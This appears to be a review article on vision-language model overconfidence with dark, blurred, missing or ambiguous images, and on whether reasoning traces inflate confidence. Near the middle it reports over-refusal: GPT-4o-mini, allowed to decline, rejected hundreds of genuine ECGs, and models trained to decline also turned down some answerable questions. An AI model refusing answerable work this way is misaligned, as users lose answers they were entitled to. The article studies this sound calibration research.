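# Overconfidence in reasoning models when visual evidence is ambiguous, and whether chain-of-thought raises stated certainty

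## What confidence means in a model that reads images, and how it is measured

A vision-language model takes images (or video) and text as input and writes text. It makes mistakes, so users want a measure of how far to trust each answer, and the simplest is to ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Researchers have begun to study how confidence changes when an image is too dark, blurred or ambiguous to support an answer, and whether confidence rises when the model first writes out its reasoning step by step.

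*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of dishes that had been darkened to 15% of their original brightness and had noise added. The model had to pick the right dish from four names and reply in two lines, following the example "Answer: pizza" and "Confidence: 85". It chose correctly 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.87. When it chose the wrong dish, it usually stated a confidence of about 90%. On the undamaged photographs, it was right 99% of the time and its stated confidence was almost the same.

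### From picture to answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design of these models. A visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, then adjusts each vector using information from the others. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens alongside the text tokens (words and pieces of words) of the question. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that recurs in this research, a small network also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). With 16-pixel patches, one token would cover a square 32 pixels wide. The encoder produces a vector for every patch, whether black or sharp, and nothing in this design marks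 a black patch as unreadable.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far, and then takes the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. For an input $x$, the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens is the product

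$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

In the food experiment, the model also wrote "90" because those digits were likely to follow the prompt, the picture and the answer.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Some models write one because the prompt tells them to think step by step. Developers train reasoning-trained models to write one unprompted, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs). The Qwen developers fine-tune Qwen3-VL on long chains of thought, train it to imitate stronger models, and then apply reinforcement learning. They release separate "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. Other models, such as the text-only Qwen3 models, can answer with or without a trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns reasoning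 off in these models by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, after which the model has learned to answer directly.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the effect of reasoning in two ways. They ran the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a request for reasoning. The model's parameters are identical in both conditions, so any change must come from the prompt and the trace. They also compared that model with its reasoning-trained counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Those two differ in training as well, so a shift in confidence could come from either the training or the reasoning. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, further divide reasoning-trained models into those that reason mainly in text and those, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, that also use images in their reasoning steps.

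### Four signals that go by the name of confidence

Researchers can measure stated confidence without access to the inside of the model, but they collect it in different ways. Ferdous took it from the same reply as the answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) feeds the model's answer back with a separate request for a number, and drops replies that contain none. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), Dang, Jiang and colleagues had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, and entered 50 out of 100 wherever the number was missing. These choices matter when models often fail to give a usable number. SmolVLM, the other model in the food experiment, did so in one of fifteen pilot attempts. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before reasoning and confidence stated afterwards as different quantities. The first can only estimate whether the model will solve the question, while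 the second concerns a particular answer.

Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its final answer. Measuring it requires access to the model's output distribution. If the answer has more than one token, the token probabilities can be combined in several ways. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45, the geometric mean is 0.67 and the arithmetic mean is 0.70. The product penalises long answers, so many studies prefer one of the means.

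Self-check probability goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who showed text-only models their own proposed answers and read off the probability that the model gave to "true". In the version that Welch and colleagues use, the model receives the image, the question and its answer, along with a request to reply yes or no as to whether the answer is correct. The score is

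$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

They call this "self-reported confidence", which is easy to confuse with stated confidence. The researcher computes the number from the model's token probabilities, and the model never writes one itself.

Agreement, or consistency, is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Welch and colleagues draw ten replies per question and take the fraction that give the most common answer, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, but it takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single reply. It can be misleading for poor images, because a model that misreads a shadow the same way every time will score 1.0.

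The signals disagree partly because answer-token probability measures how predictable the answer's words are in their context, and contexts differ. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of text-only questions, the same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers by score also changed. A reasoning trace is also text before the answer, and it is usually much longer than an instruction. The wording of the answer affects the score too. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" express the same answer but split its probability between them, so a model can give a low token score to an answer whose meaning is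 hardly in doubt.

Stated confidence mostly reflects something other than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions without images, mostly with reasoning switched off. Six measures built from the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated and token-based confidence as "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". If that also holds for models that read images, there is no reason to expect reasoning to move all four signals in the same direction.

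### Three kinds of poor visual evidence

A degraded image may still have one right answer, as a photograph of ramen does in bad light. The ideal confidence is then the model's actual chance of being right on similar pictures, which averaged 0.22 for the darkened dishes above. That chance depends on the model as well as the picture. When Ferdous (2026) repeated the test with equally severe darkening in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 80%, so those images still contain a good deal of evidence. The same 2-billion-parameter model that had scored 22% now scored 60%. Differences in scoring may explain part of that increase, since the second study took care to credit replies that gave only the name of the dish. The 0.22 is therefore unreliable, but a stated confidence of 0.87 would be too high even for a model that was right 60% of the time.

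Other images are sharp but support several defensible readings. In an example from *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), people asked to find the white wine bottle in a picture answered "not visible" and "empty". Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. *AQuA* (2026) includes a query about the shape of "this furniture", and the appropriate reply is to ask which piece. The ideal confidence in such cases depends on how answers are scored. With two equally good readings, it is 0.5 if only one counts as correct and close to 1 if either does, and the better reply often gives both or asks for clarification. Answer-token probabilities normalised over the options must add up to 1, so a model with two good readings and a model that has no idea which of two options is right can both show 0.5 for each. Dang and colleagues note that stated scores for each option have no such constraint, so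 a model can rate two options high, or all of them low.

An image offers insufficient evidence when it lacks what anyone would need to determine the answer. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) gives the example of asking whether a woman in a photograph has perfect pitch. A model should be no more confident in any specific answer than background knowledge warrants, and it should be highly confident that the picture does not settle the question. It should abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that the evidence is inadequate. A model that writes "cannot tell, 95% sure" about the woman's pitch is therefore well calibrated, and researchers who pool such replies with ordinary answers need to specify what the confidence figures refer to. When a model must choose among four options and nothing favours any of them, its confidence in its choice should ideally be 0.25.

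The categories overlap, since a degraded image becomes an empty one if it is dark enough. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) separates questions that fail because the image is unrecognizable from those where the image is recognizable but doesn't contain the answer. The prompt in *HalluPrism* (2026) labels both "unanswerable". A model that detects blur and little else could score well on a merged label like this. *Certainly Uncertain* (2024) instead sorts by cause, classifying ambiguity as "aleatoric" uncertainty and missing knowledge or information as "epistemic" uncertainty.

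### Scoring the confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To compute ECE, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, usually ten, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

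$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zero is best. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the level of confidence and looks only at its order. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $c$ the confidence,

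$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the main measure in Welch and colleagues, also measures how well a confidence score ranks answers. The least confident answers are rejected one by one, and the error rate among the remaining answers is plotted. With a useful score, the error rate falls faster than it does under random rejection. PRR divides the area between the score's curve and the random curve by the same area for a perfect ranking, so 0 is random and 1 is perfect. A score that tends to reject correct answers first has a negative PRR, as did a few of the scores that Welch and colleagues tested.

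Suppose three models each answer ten questions about images and get six right. Model A always gives a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives 0.7 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Model C always gives 0.6.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

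All of A's answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. B's six right answers form a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.7, and its four wrong ones form a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.5, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. B has the worst ECE of the three, but it is the only one whose confidence helps in deciding which answers to trust, since every answer with confidence above 0.6 is right. C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are right. B's average confidence is only 0.02 above its accuracy, so a model can have a large ECE with almost no overconfidence overall.

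Real models come close to this pattern. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Qwen2-VL-2B at full precision was right about 90% of the time across clean and damaged images. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, close to model C. Its answer-token probability had a worse ECE (0.053) but a better AUROC (0.95). Ferdous concludes that AUROC is the better guide when confidence hardly varies. However, according to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), neither AUROC nor ECE can show whether a model's stated confidence depends on its reasoning trace at all.

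### Three questions in one

Asking whether reasoning makes a model overconfident therefore involves at least three questions: whether reasoning raises average confidence, whether it raises confidence more than accuracy, and whether it makes confidence better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence while reducing its overconfidence. Suppose it lifts accuracy from 60% to 80% and average confidence from 0.90 to 0.95. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, halves from 0.30 to 0.15. But if the model gives 0.95 every time, its AUROC is still 0.5 and nobody can tell from its confidence which fifth of the answers is wrong. Overconfidence can also grow. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that in small text-only models, on questions built as reasoning traps, a larger reasoning budget can inflate confidence without a proportional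 gain in correctness. These effects also need to be measured separately for each of the four signals. A paper that finds damage to the ranking by answer-token probability and a paper that finds a lower ECE for stated confidence may both be right about the same model.

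## How confident models are when the image is blurred, dark or open to several readings

When a degraded image lowers a model's accuracy, the model's confidence usually falls much less. Researchers who disagree about the effects of reasoning mostly accept this finding. The evidence covers several measures of confidence, and much of it comes from small open models that answer without reasoning first.

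### Stated confidence on damaged images

The darkened food photographs were one of 19 conditions in Ferdous's July 2026 experiment. The others were two milder levels of darkening, three levels each of JPEG compression, motion blur, glare, tilting, and shrinking followed by enlarging, and the undamaged originals. Two models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, answered 100 questions in each condition. Most of the damage had little effect on accuracy. Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 0.87 or above except in the darkest condition, where it was 0.22, yet its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 in the darkest condition, but it rarely gave a usable confidence figure.

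Rescaling can't fix confidence values that hardly vary. Ferdous tried temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all confidence values by one factor fitted on other data. On clean photographs, the model's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy, so the correction raised confidence and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the same correction increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

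The example reply in Ferdous's prompt may have encouraged the constant answers. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) varied the wording for two other small models. In fog with 1.95 metres of visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time and InternVL3.5-2B 26%. Their average stated confidence was as follows.

| Request for confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B | InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
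| Main wording | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Rate how likely the answer is to be correct | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Give a low number if the image is too unclear | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The wording of the prompt clearly affects stated confidence, but none of these prompts brought confidence close to accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B stated its highest confidence when the prompt told it to give low confidence for unclear images.

Earlier proprietary models were also overconfident, though their stated confidence changed more. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now superseded, on images with five levels of noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression. As blur increased on a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude 3 Opus changed its answer to Lake Como and its confidence gradually fell to 60%. On average, however, confidence fell more slowly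 than accuracy, and the ECE rose as the corruption became more severe. When the researchers asked for 95% confidence intervals in counting tasks, the intervals usually contained the true number less than a quarter of the time.

They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, but these came from only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, so the general trend is more reliable than any single figure. They also left refusals out of the scores. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and had the lowest ECE, so part of its advantage may come from skipping images it would have got wrong.

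Accuracy depends on the type of damage as well as its severity. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 273 questions that combined text, sound, and pictures or video. Heavy visual noise lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, while equally heavy defocus blur or loss of resolution lowered it by about one. Human annotators had already removed the damaged images and sounds that they could no longer interpret. The study measured only accuracy, but its results matter for studies of confidence, since a test that relies on blur may find little overconfidence simply because the models still answer correctly.

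### Token probabilities and ignored evidence

Ferdous also recorded the average probability of the tokens in each answer. For Qwen2-VL, this average separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, except under the most severe darkening. Under heavy glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, token probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. Under moderate darkening, where it made eight mistakes, the figures were 0.92 and 0.61.

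On the darkest photographs, the advantage disappeared. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance), and stated confidence had 0.68. Accuracy collapsed, but average token probability was only 0.057 lower than on clean photographs. SmolVLM's token probability was a weaker guide in general, and its AUROC dropped to 0.54 in the same condition. A system that used either signal to decide when to consult a person would therefore fail on the photographs where human help is most necessary.

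The evidence favoring token probability over stated confidence under mild image damage is weaker than it appears. Ferdous names four conditions in which token probability's lead is statistically robust, but Qwen2-VL got 99 of 100 photographs right in each, so each AUROC depends on where a single wrong answer falls in the ranking. The results for glare and moderate darkness are better evidence, though they come from one author, one set of food photographs and one model. Neither of the models tested was reasoning-trained, and the four-choice format gave them no way to decline to answer.

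*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* offers one reason why token probabilities can stay high: the damage often has little effect on the output at all. The study blurs the part of the picture that the question concerns and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version and $q$ the question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two distributions are identical. Across six models and three benchmarks, the KL was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of samples. Blurring the whole picture had a much larger effect. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B, only about 6% of samples stayed below 0.05.

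The visual encoders' output did contain information about the local blur. On 83 samples where Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed, a simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time. The models' most likely token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same samples. An unchanged answer can still be reasonable, because a blurred bus may be recognisable and the street around it makes a bus likely. The range of 40% to 97% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often models ignore the relevant region.

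On HallusionBench, a benchmark of charts and visual illusions, typically 25% to 30% of the fifth of samples least sensitive to blurring were wrong and had above-median token probability. These made up 5% to 6% of all answers. The share was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with sensitivity to the blur (between −0.08 and 0.05 on a benchmark that asks whether objects are present), so a user could not have told from the stated number whether the relevant part of the picture had affected the answer.

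### Why repeated answers can agree on a misleading image

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that agreement between sampled answers is often a poor guide to a model's uncertainty about an image, because sampling adds randomness only when the model picks its words. If the internal representation of the image already points strongly to "pouch", then "pouch" has a probability close to 1 and a model sampled ten times will answer "pouch" every time, even if the object is a bag.

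To test this, they took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and measured how definite its representation of each image was. They converted every visual token into a probability distribution over the vocabulary and averaged the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. When entropy was high, the model's repeated answers varied, as they should when it is wrong, but when entropy was low, the wrong answers tended to agree. Adding slight noise to the image made these low-entropy answers vary more, and the increase was statistically significant in three of four combinations of model and dataset.

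Their method, visual semantic entropy, makes ten slightly noisy copies of the image and samples one answer for each. The question stays the same, because rewording it shifted the combined representation of image and question more than four times as far as the noise did. A language model then groups the answers by meaning. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers, and $d(p_k, p_{k'})$ is the distance in meaning between the most typical answers of two groups, the uncertainty is

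$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}).$$

Ten answers of "pouch" give zero. If seven answers are "pouch" and three are "bag", and the distance between the two words is 0.5, the result is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21.

The table shows the AUROC of four signals. Ordinary semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to the unaltered image vary in meaning, and token entropy measures how spread out the token probabilities are.

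| Dataset and model | Stated confidence | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma 3 | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP, Gemma 3 | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
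| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

A-OKVQA contains general-knowledge questions about ordinary pictures. On VILP, stated confidence was close to chance. Even the new method reached only about 0.65 there, and for Gemma 3 it barely beat ordinary semantic entropy.

The images in VILP and VLMs Are Biased, which Huy and colleagues call ambiguous, are more misleading than ambiguous, because they still have a right answer. In VILP, the wording suggests one answer and the picture shows another. VLMs Are Biased uses pictures that can lead a model to repeat a memorised association. It is also not entirely clear what the noise brings out. On A-OKVQA, the score reached 0.791 when the noise covered only the objects named in the question and answers, and 0.752 when it covered everything else. Without noise, the same way of grouping answers gave Qwen2.5-VL 0.711, so much of the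 gain doesn't depend on disturbing those objects.

### Permission to decline

Galaxy photographs come closer to real ambiguity, because the people who classify them often disagree. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, looked mainly at whether models declined to answer, and did not ask for a confidence number. They asked models including GPT-4o-mini and several from the Qwen family to sort 5,000 galaxies into four types. Accuracy fell as disagreement among the human volunteers rose, and letting the models answer "unknown" helped only slightly. The models' repeated answers did not reflect the ambiguity either, and their captions were no more varied for the galaxies that divided the volunteers.

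Giving models permission to abstain worked much better on noisy photographs of everyday objects. Wang and Nalisnick added a sentence telling the model to return "unknown" if it found the image ambiguous and could not classify it confidently. The models then rejected more images as the noise increased, and were right much more often on the ones they classified. Depending on the model, they also rejected 72% to 99% of clear photographs that belonged to none of the ten available categories, and at least 96% of their rejections in this test were correct. Without the extra sentence, models often picked a category anyway, which Wang and Nalisnick attribute to a tendency to follow instructions strictly. If that is right, some apparent overconfidence comes from prompts that demand an answer.

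Permission to decline can also produce too many refusals. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 real electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) with 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it also rejected nearly 900 real ECGs. In the fog experiment, models declined more often as their accuracy fell when the option to decline named poor visibility as the reason. For some models, this increase was much smaller when the option was a plain "I don't know".

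Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, followed individual medical images as they added noise or blur in steps until the picture was black. They read the model's choice from its probabilities for the answer options, including abstaining. The analysis covers only MedGemma, a medical model from Google, because the other two models they screened gave too few confident correct answers on clean images. One of these, Ovis, abstained on almost every clean image in two of the three datasets.

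Hao and Floresca started with cases that MedGemma had answered correctly with high confidence, then found the first step of image damage at which its share of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. At that step, MedGemma still chose a substantive answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. These figures are not rates of unjustified confidence, because they include correct answers and some images may still have contained enough evidence. Hao and Floresca also describe an earlier benchmark, MedQ-Deg, in which agreement among the answers of 40 medical models stayed high or rose as damage reduced their accuracy.

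### When there is no image

The most extreme test is to remove the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, sent them without one, and counted how often a model described the missing image without expressing doubt or saying it was making an assumption. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmark tests often use, most of them did it 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images it had not been given, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than a normal result.

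This measure captures confident wording, and a model that never hedges might still state a low number if asked, though the few available figures suggest it would not. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's stated confidence in its chosen answer was 57 out of 100 with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or no image. Its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or below.

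*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced each picture with a detailed written description and found that LLaVA, an open model, became severely overconfident. Generating a new picture from the description partly restored its calibration. Lost information is only part of the problem, because the model's confidence was evidently less reliable without visual input even when the text contained most of the same content.

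Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns by assigning high probability to the correct answer $A$, given a question $Q$ and an image $V$. The lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains once it has both. A model that ignores the image can reach $H(A \mid Q)$. The penalty for not looking is the difference:

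$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

An image adds little information when the question alone makes the answer easy to predict. If the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that ignores it loses 1 bit of information per question when half the answers are "yes", but only 0.47 bits when 90% are. Real questions can be this predictable. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual benchmark accuracy without the images. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise confident answers in those cases.

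Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on questions paired with a black image or with a real image of something else. Without additional training, the models answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Training on similar examples in which the correct response was to decline lowered the rate to between 3% and 18%. The training also made models decline some questions that the image did answer. Across four training runs of the same model, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

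## The view that reasoning commits the model to its answer and inflates its confidence

Most of the models in the previous section answered directly. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on the text it has just written as well as on the image. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, March 2026) makes the most thorough case that conditioning on this text makes vision-language models overconfident. The evidence is strong for answer-token probability but much weaker for the confidence that a model states.

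### How a trace makes its own answer predictable

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. Suppose a model has to name the breed of a dog in a photograph. When it answers directly, it gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6 and "basset hound" 0.4. When it reasons first, it writes that the dog's long legs rule out a basset hound. "Beagle" is then the obvious way to finish the text, so its probability rises to 0.98, even if the model misjudged the legs. The 0.98 measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning trace, not how likely it is to be correct. The trace doesn't have to name the answer for this to happen, as long as the reasoning points to it.

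Let $s(\hat{y} \mid x)$ be the token-based confidence in the model's answer $\hat{y}$ given the image and question $x$, and let $s(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$ be the same score after the trace $r$. The confidence shift is

$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

Welch and colleagues claim that this shift is positive on average, and that it is about equal for right and wrong answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{wrong}].$$

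The model's uncertainty doesn't have to disappear for this to happen. Over all the traces a model might write, the probability of an answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

If six traces in ten favour "beagle", four favour "basset hound", and the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the breed its trace favours, the probability of "beagle" averaged over traces is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. A single reply shows 0.98 because most of the uncertainty lies in which trace the model writes.

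### What happened to the ranking of answers

Welch and colleagues used four datasets: photographs of pets (Oxford-IIIT Pet), questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), exam questions from many disciplines (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and mathematical problems with figures (MathVista). The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of token entropy, averaged over the tokens of the answer, with accuracy in brackets. The first two columns are results for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, and the third is for its reasoning-trained counterpart.

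| Dataset | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs | 0.735 (79.3%) | 0.205 (76.2%) | 0.086 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 (55.9%) | 0.174 (52.1%) | 0.065 (56.0%) |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 (38.1%) | 0.376 (46.0%) | 0.403 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.413 (63.6%) | 0.171 (70.4%) | −0.056 (80.3%) |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right far more often than the ordinary model, but its token entropy was no longer useful for identifying the remaining mistakes. This loss of usefulness was smallest on the exam questions.

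The supplement extends the comparison to Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3-9B and Gemma 3 4B. In all 16 combinations of the four prompted models and four datasets, each of the three token-based scores that need only a single reply ranked answers worse after reasoning. The size of the drop varied. For Qwen3-VL-32B on the pet photographs, the PRR of the product of the token probabilities fell from 0.644 to 0.010, even though accuracy rose from 82.2% to 86.4%. For Gemma 3 on OK-VQA, the PRR of the same score fell only from 0.333 to 0.244.

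Calibration usually got worse too. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the product rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons. On the exam questions, InternVL3-9B's ECE rose from 0.168 to 0.468 even though its accuracy hardly changed (28.9% and 29.8%). But on the pet photographs, Gemma 3's ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.161, although its PRR also fell, from 0.498 to 0.200.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Data from Welch and colleagues contradict the simplest rival explanation, that longer traces produce more confidence. After controlling for correctness, they found that longer traces went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), however, reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Even short traces made uncertainty estimates less reliable. On OK-VQA, the prompted Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average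 of 49 tokens before answering, and the PRR of its token entropy still fell by two thirds.

Confidence rose with the number of times the reasoning trace mentioned the final answer, even among wrong answers. Models could be repeating answers that the picture supports, which would produce the same correlation, so Welch and colleagues edited the traces. They took about 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had named its eventual answer while reasoning, replaced every exact mention of that answer with a mask token, and recomputed the answer's probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

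| Condition | PRR, OK-VQA | PRR, MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning, trace intact | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, with confidence measured as the product of the token probabilities, hiding the answer recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality, while random masking recovered about 19%. The answer was the same in all three reasoning conditions, so accuracy can't explain the difference. This is the paper's best evidence that the trace inflates confidence.

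The result is weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Random masking made the ranking worse there, and Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may remove tokens that the mathematical reasoning needs. A worked calculation may also fix its result whether or not the number appears. For example, the 19 is easy to infer from "12 plus 7 equals" even when it is hidden. That would fit implicit answer conditioning, but the masking test can't confirm it.

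Two smaller experiments also support this view. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues cut each trace off at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. As the trace got longer, that probability grew at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. On 200 questions, they also had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. By the second round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, although its accuracy wasn't improving.

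### Does an equal shift explain the damage?

Raising the scores of right and wrong answers by the same average amount can't worsen the ranking by itself. If reasoning added 0.1 to every score, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the PRR. The ranking gets worse only if the shifts also vary from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose two right answers start at 0.60 and a wrong one at 0.50. Reasoning raises the right answers by 0.35 and 0.05, an average of 0.20, and raises the wrong one by 0.20. The right answers now score 0.95 and 0.65, and the wrong one ranks between them at 0.70. Plausible sources of such variation are the link between confidence and answer mentions, and the upper limit of 1, which squeezes the scores together until small differences determine their order.

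An earlier study, *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on more than 15,000 text-only questions from 57 subjects. All seven gave their chosen option a higher probability when they reasoned first, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Right answers usually start with higher probabilities and have less room to rise, which may account for part of the difference.

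Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of reasoning on confidence from its effect on the choice of answer. Across all questions, reasoning raised the ECE of five models but lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy improved. On the questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the ECE rose for all seven, from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on these questions is identical in the two conditions, so the whole change in ECE comes from the probabilities.

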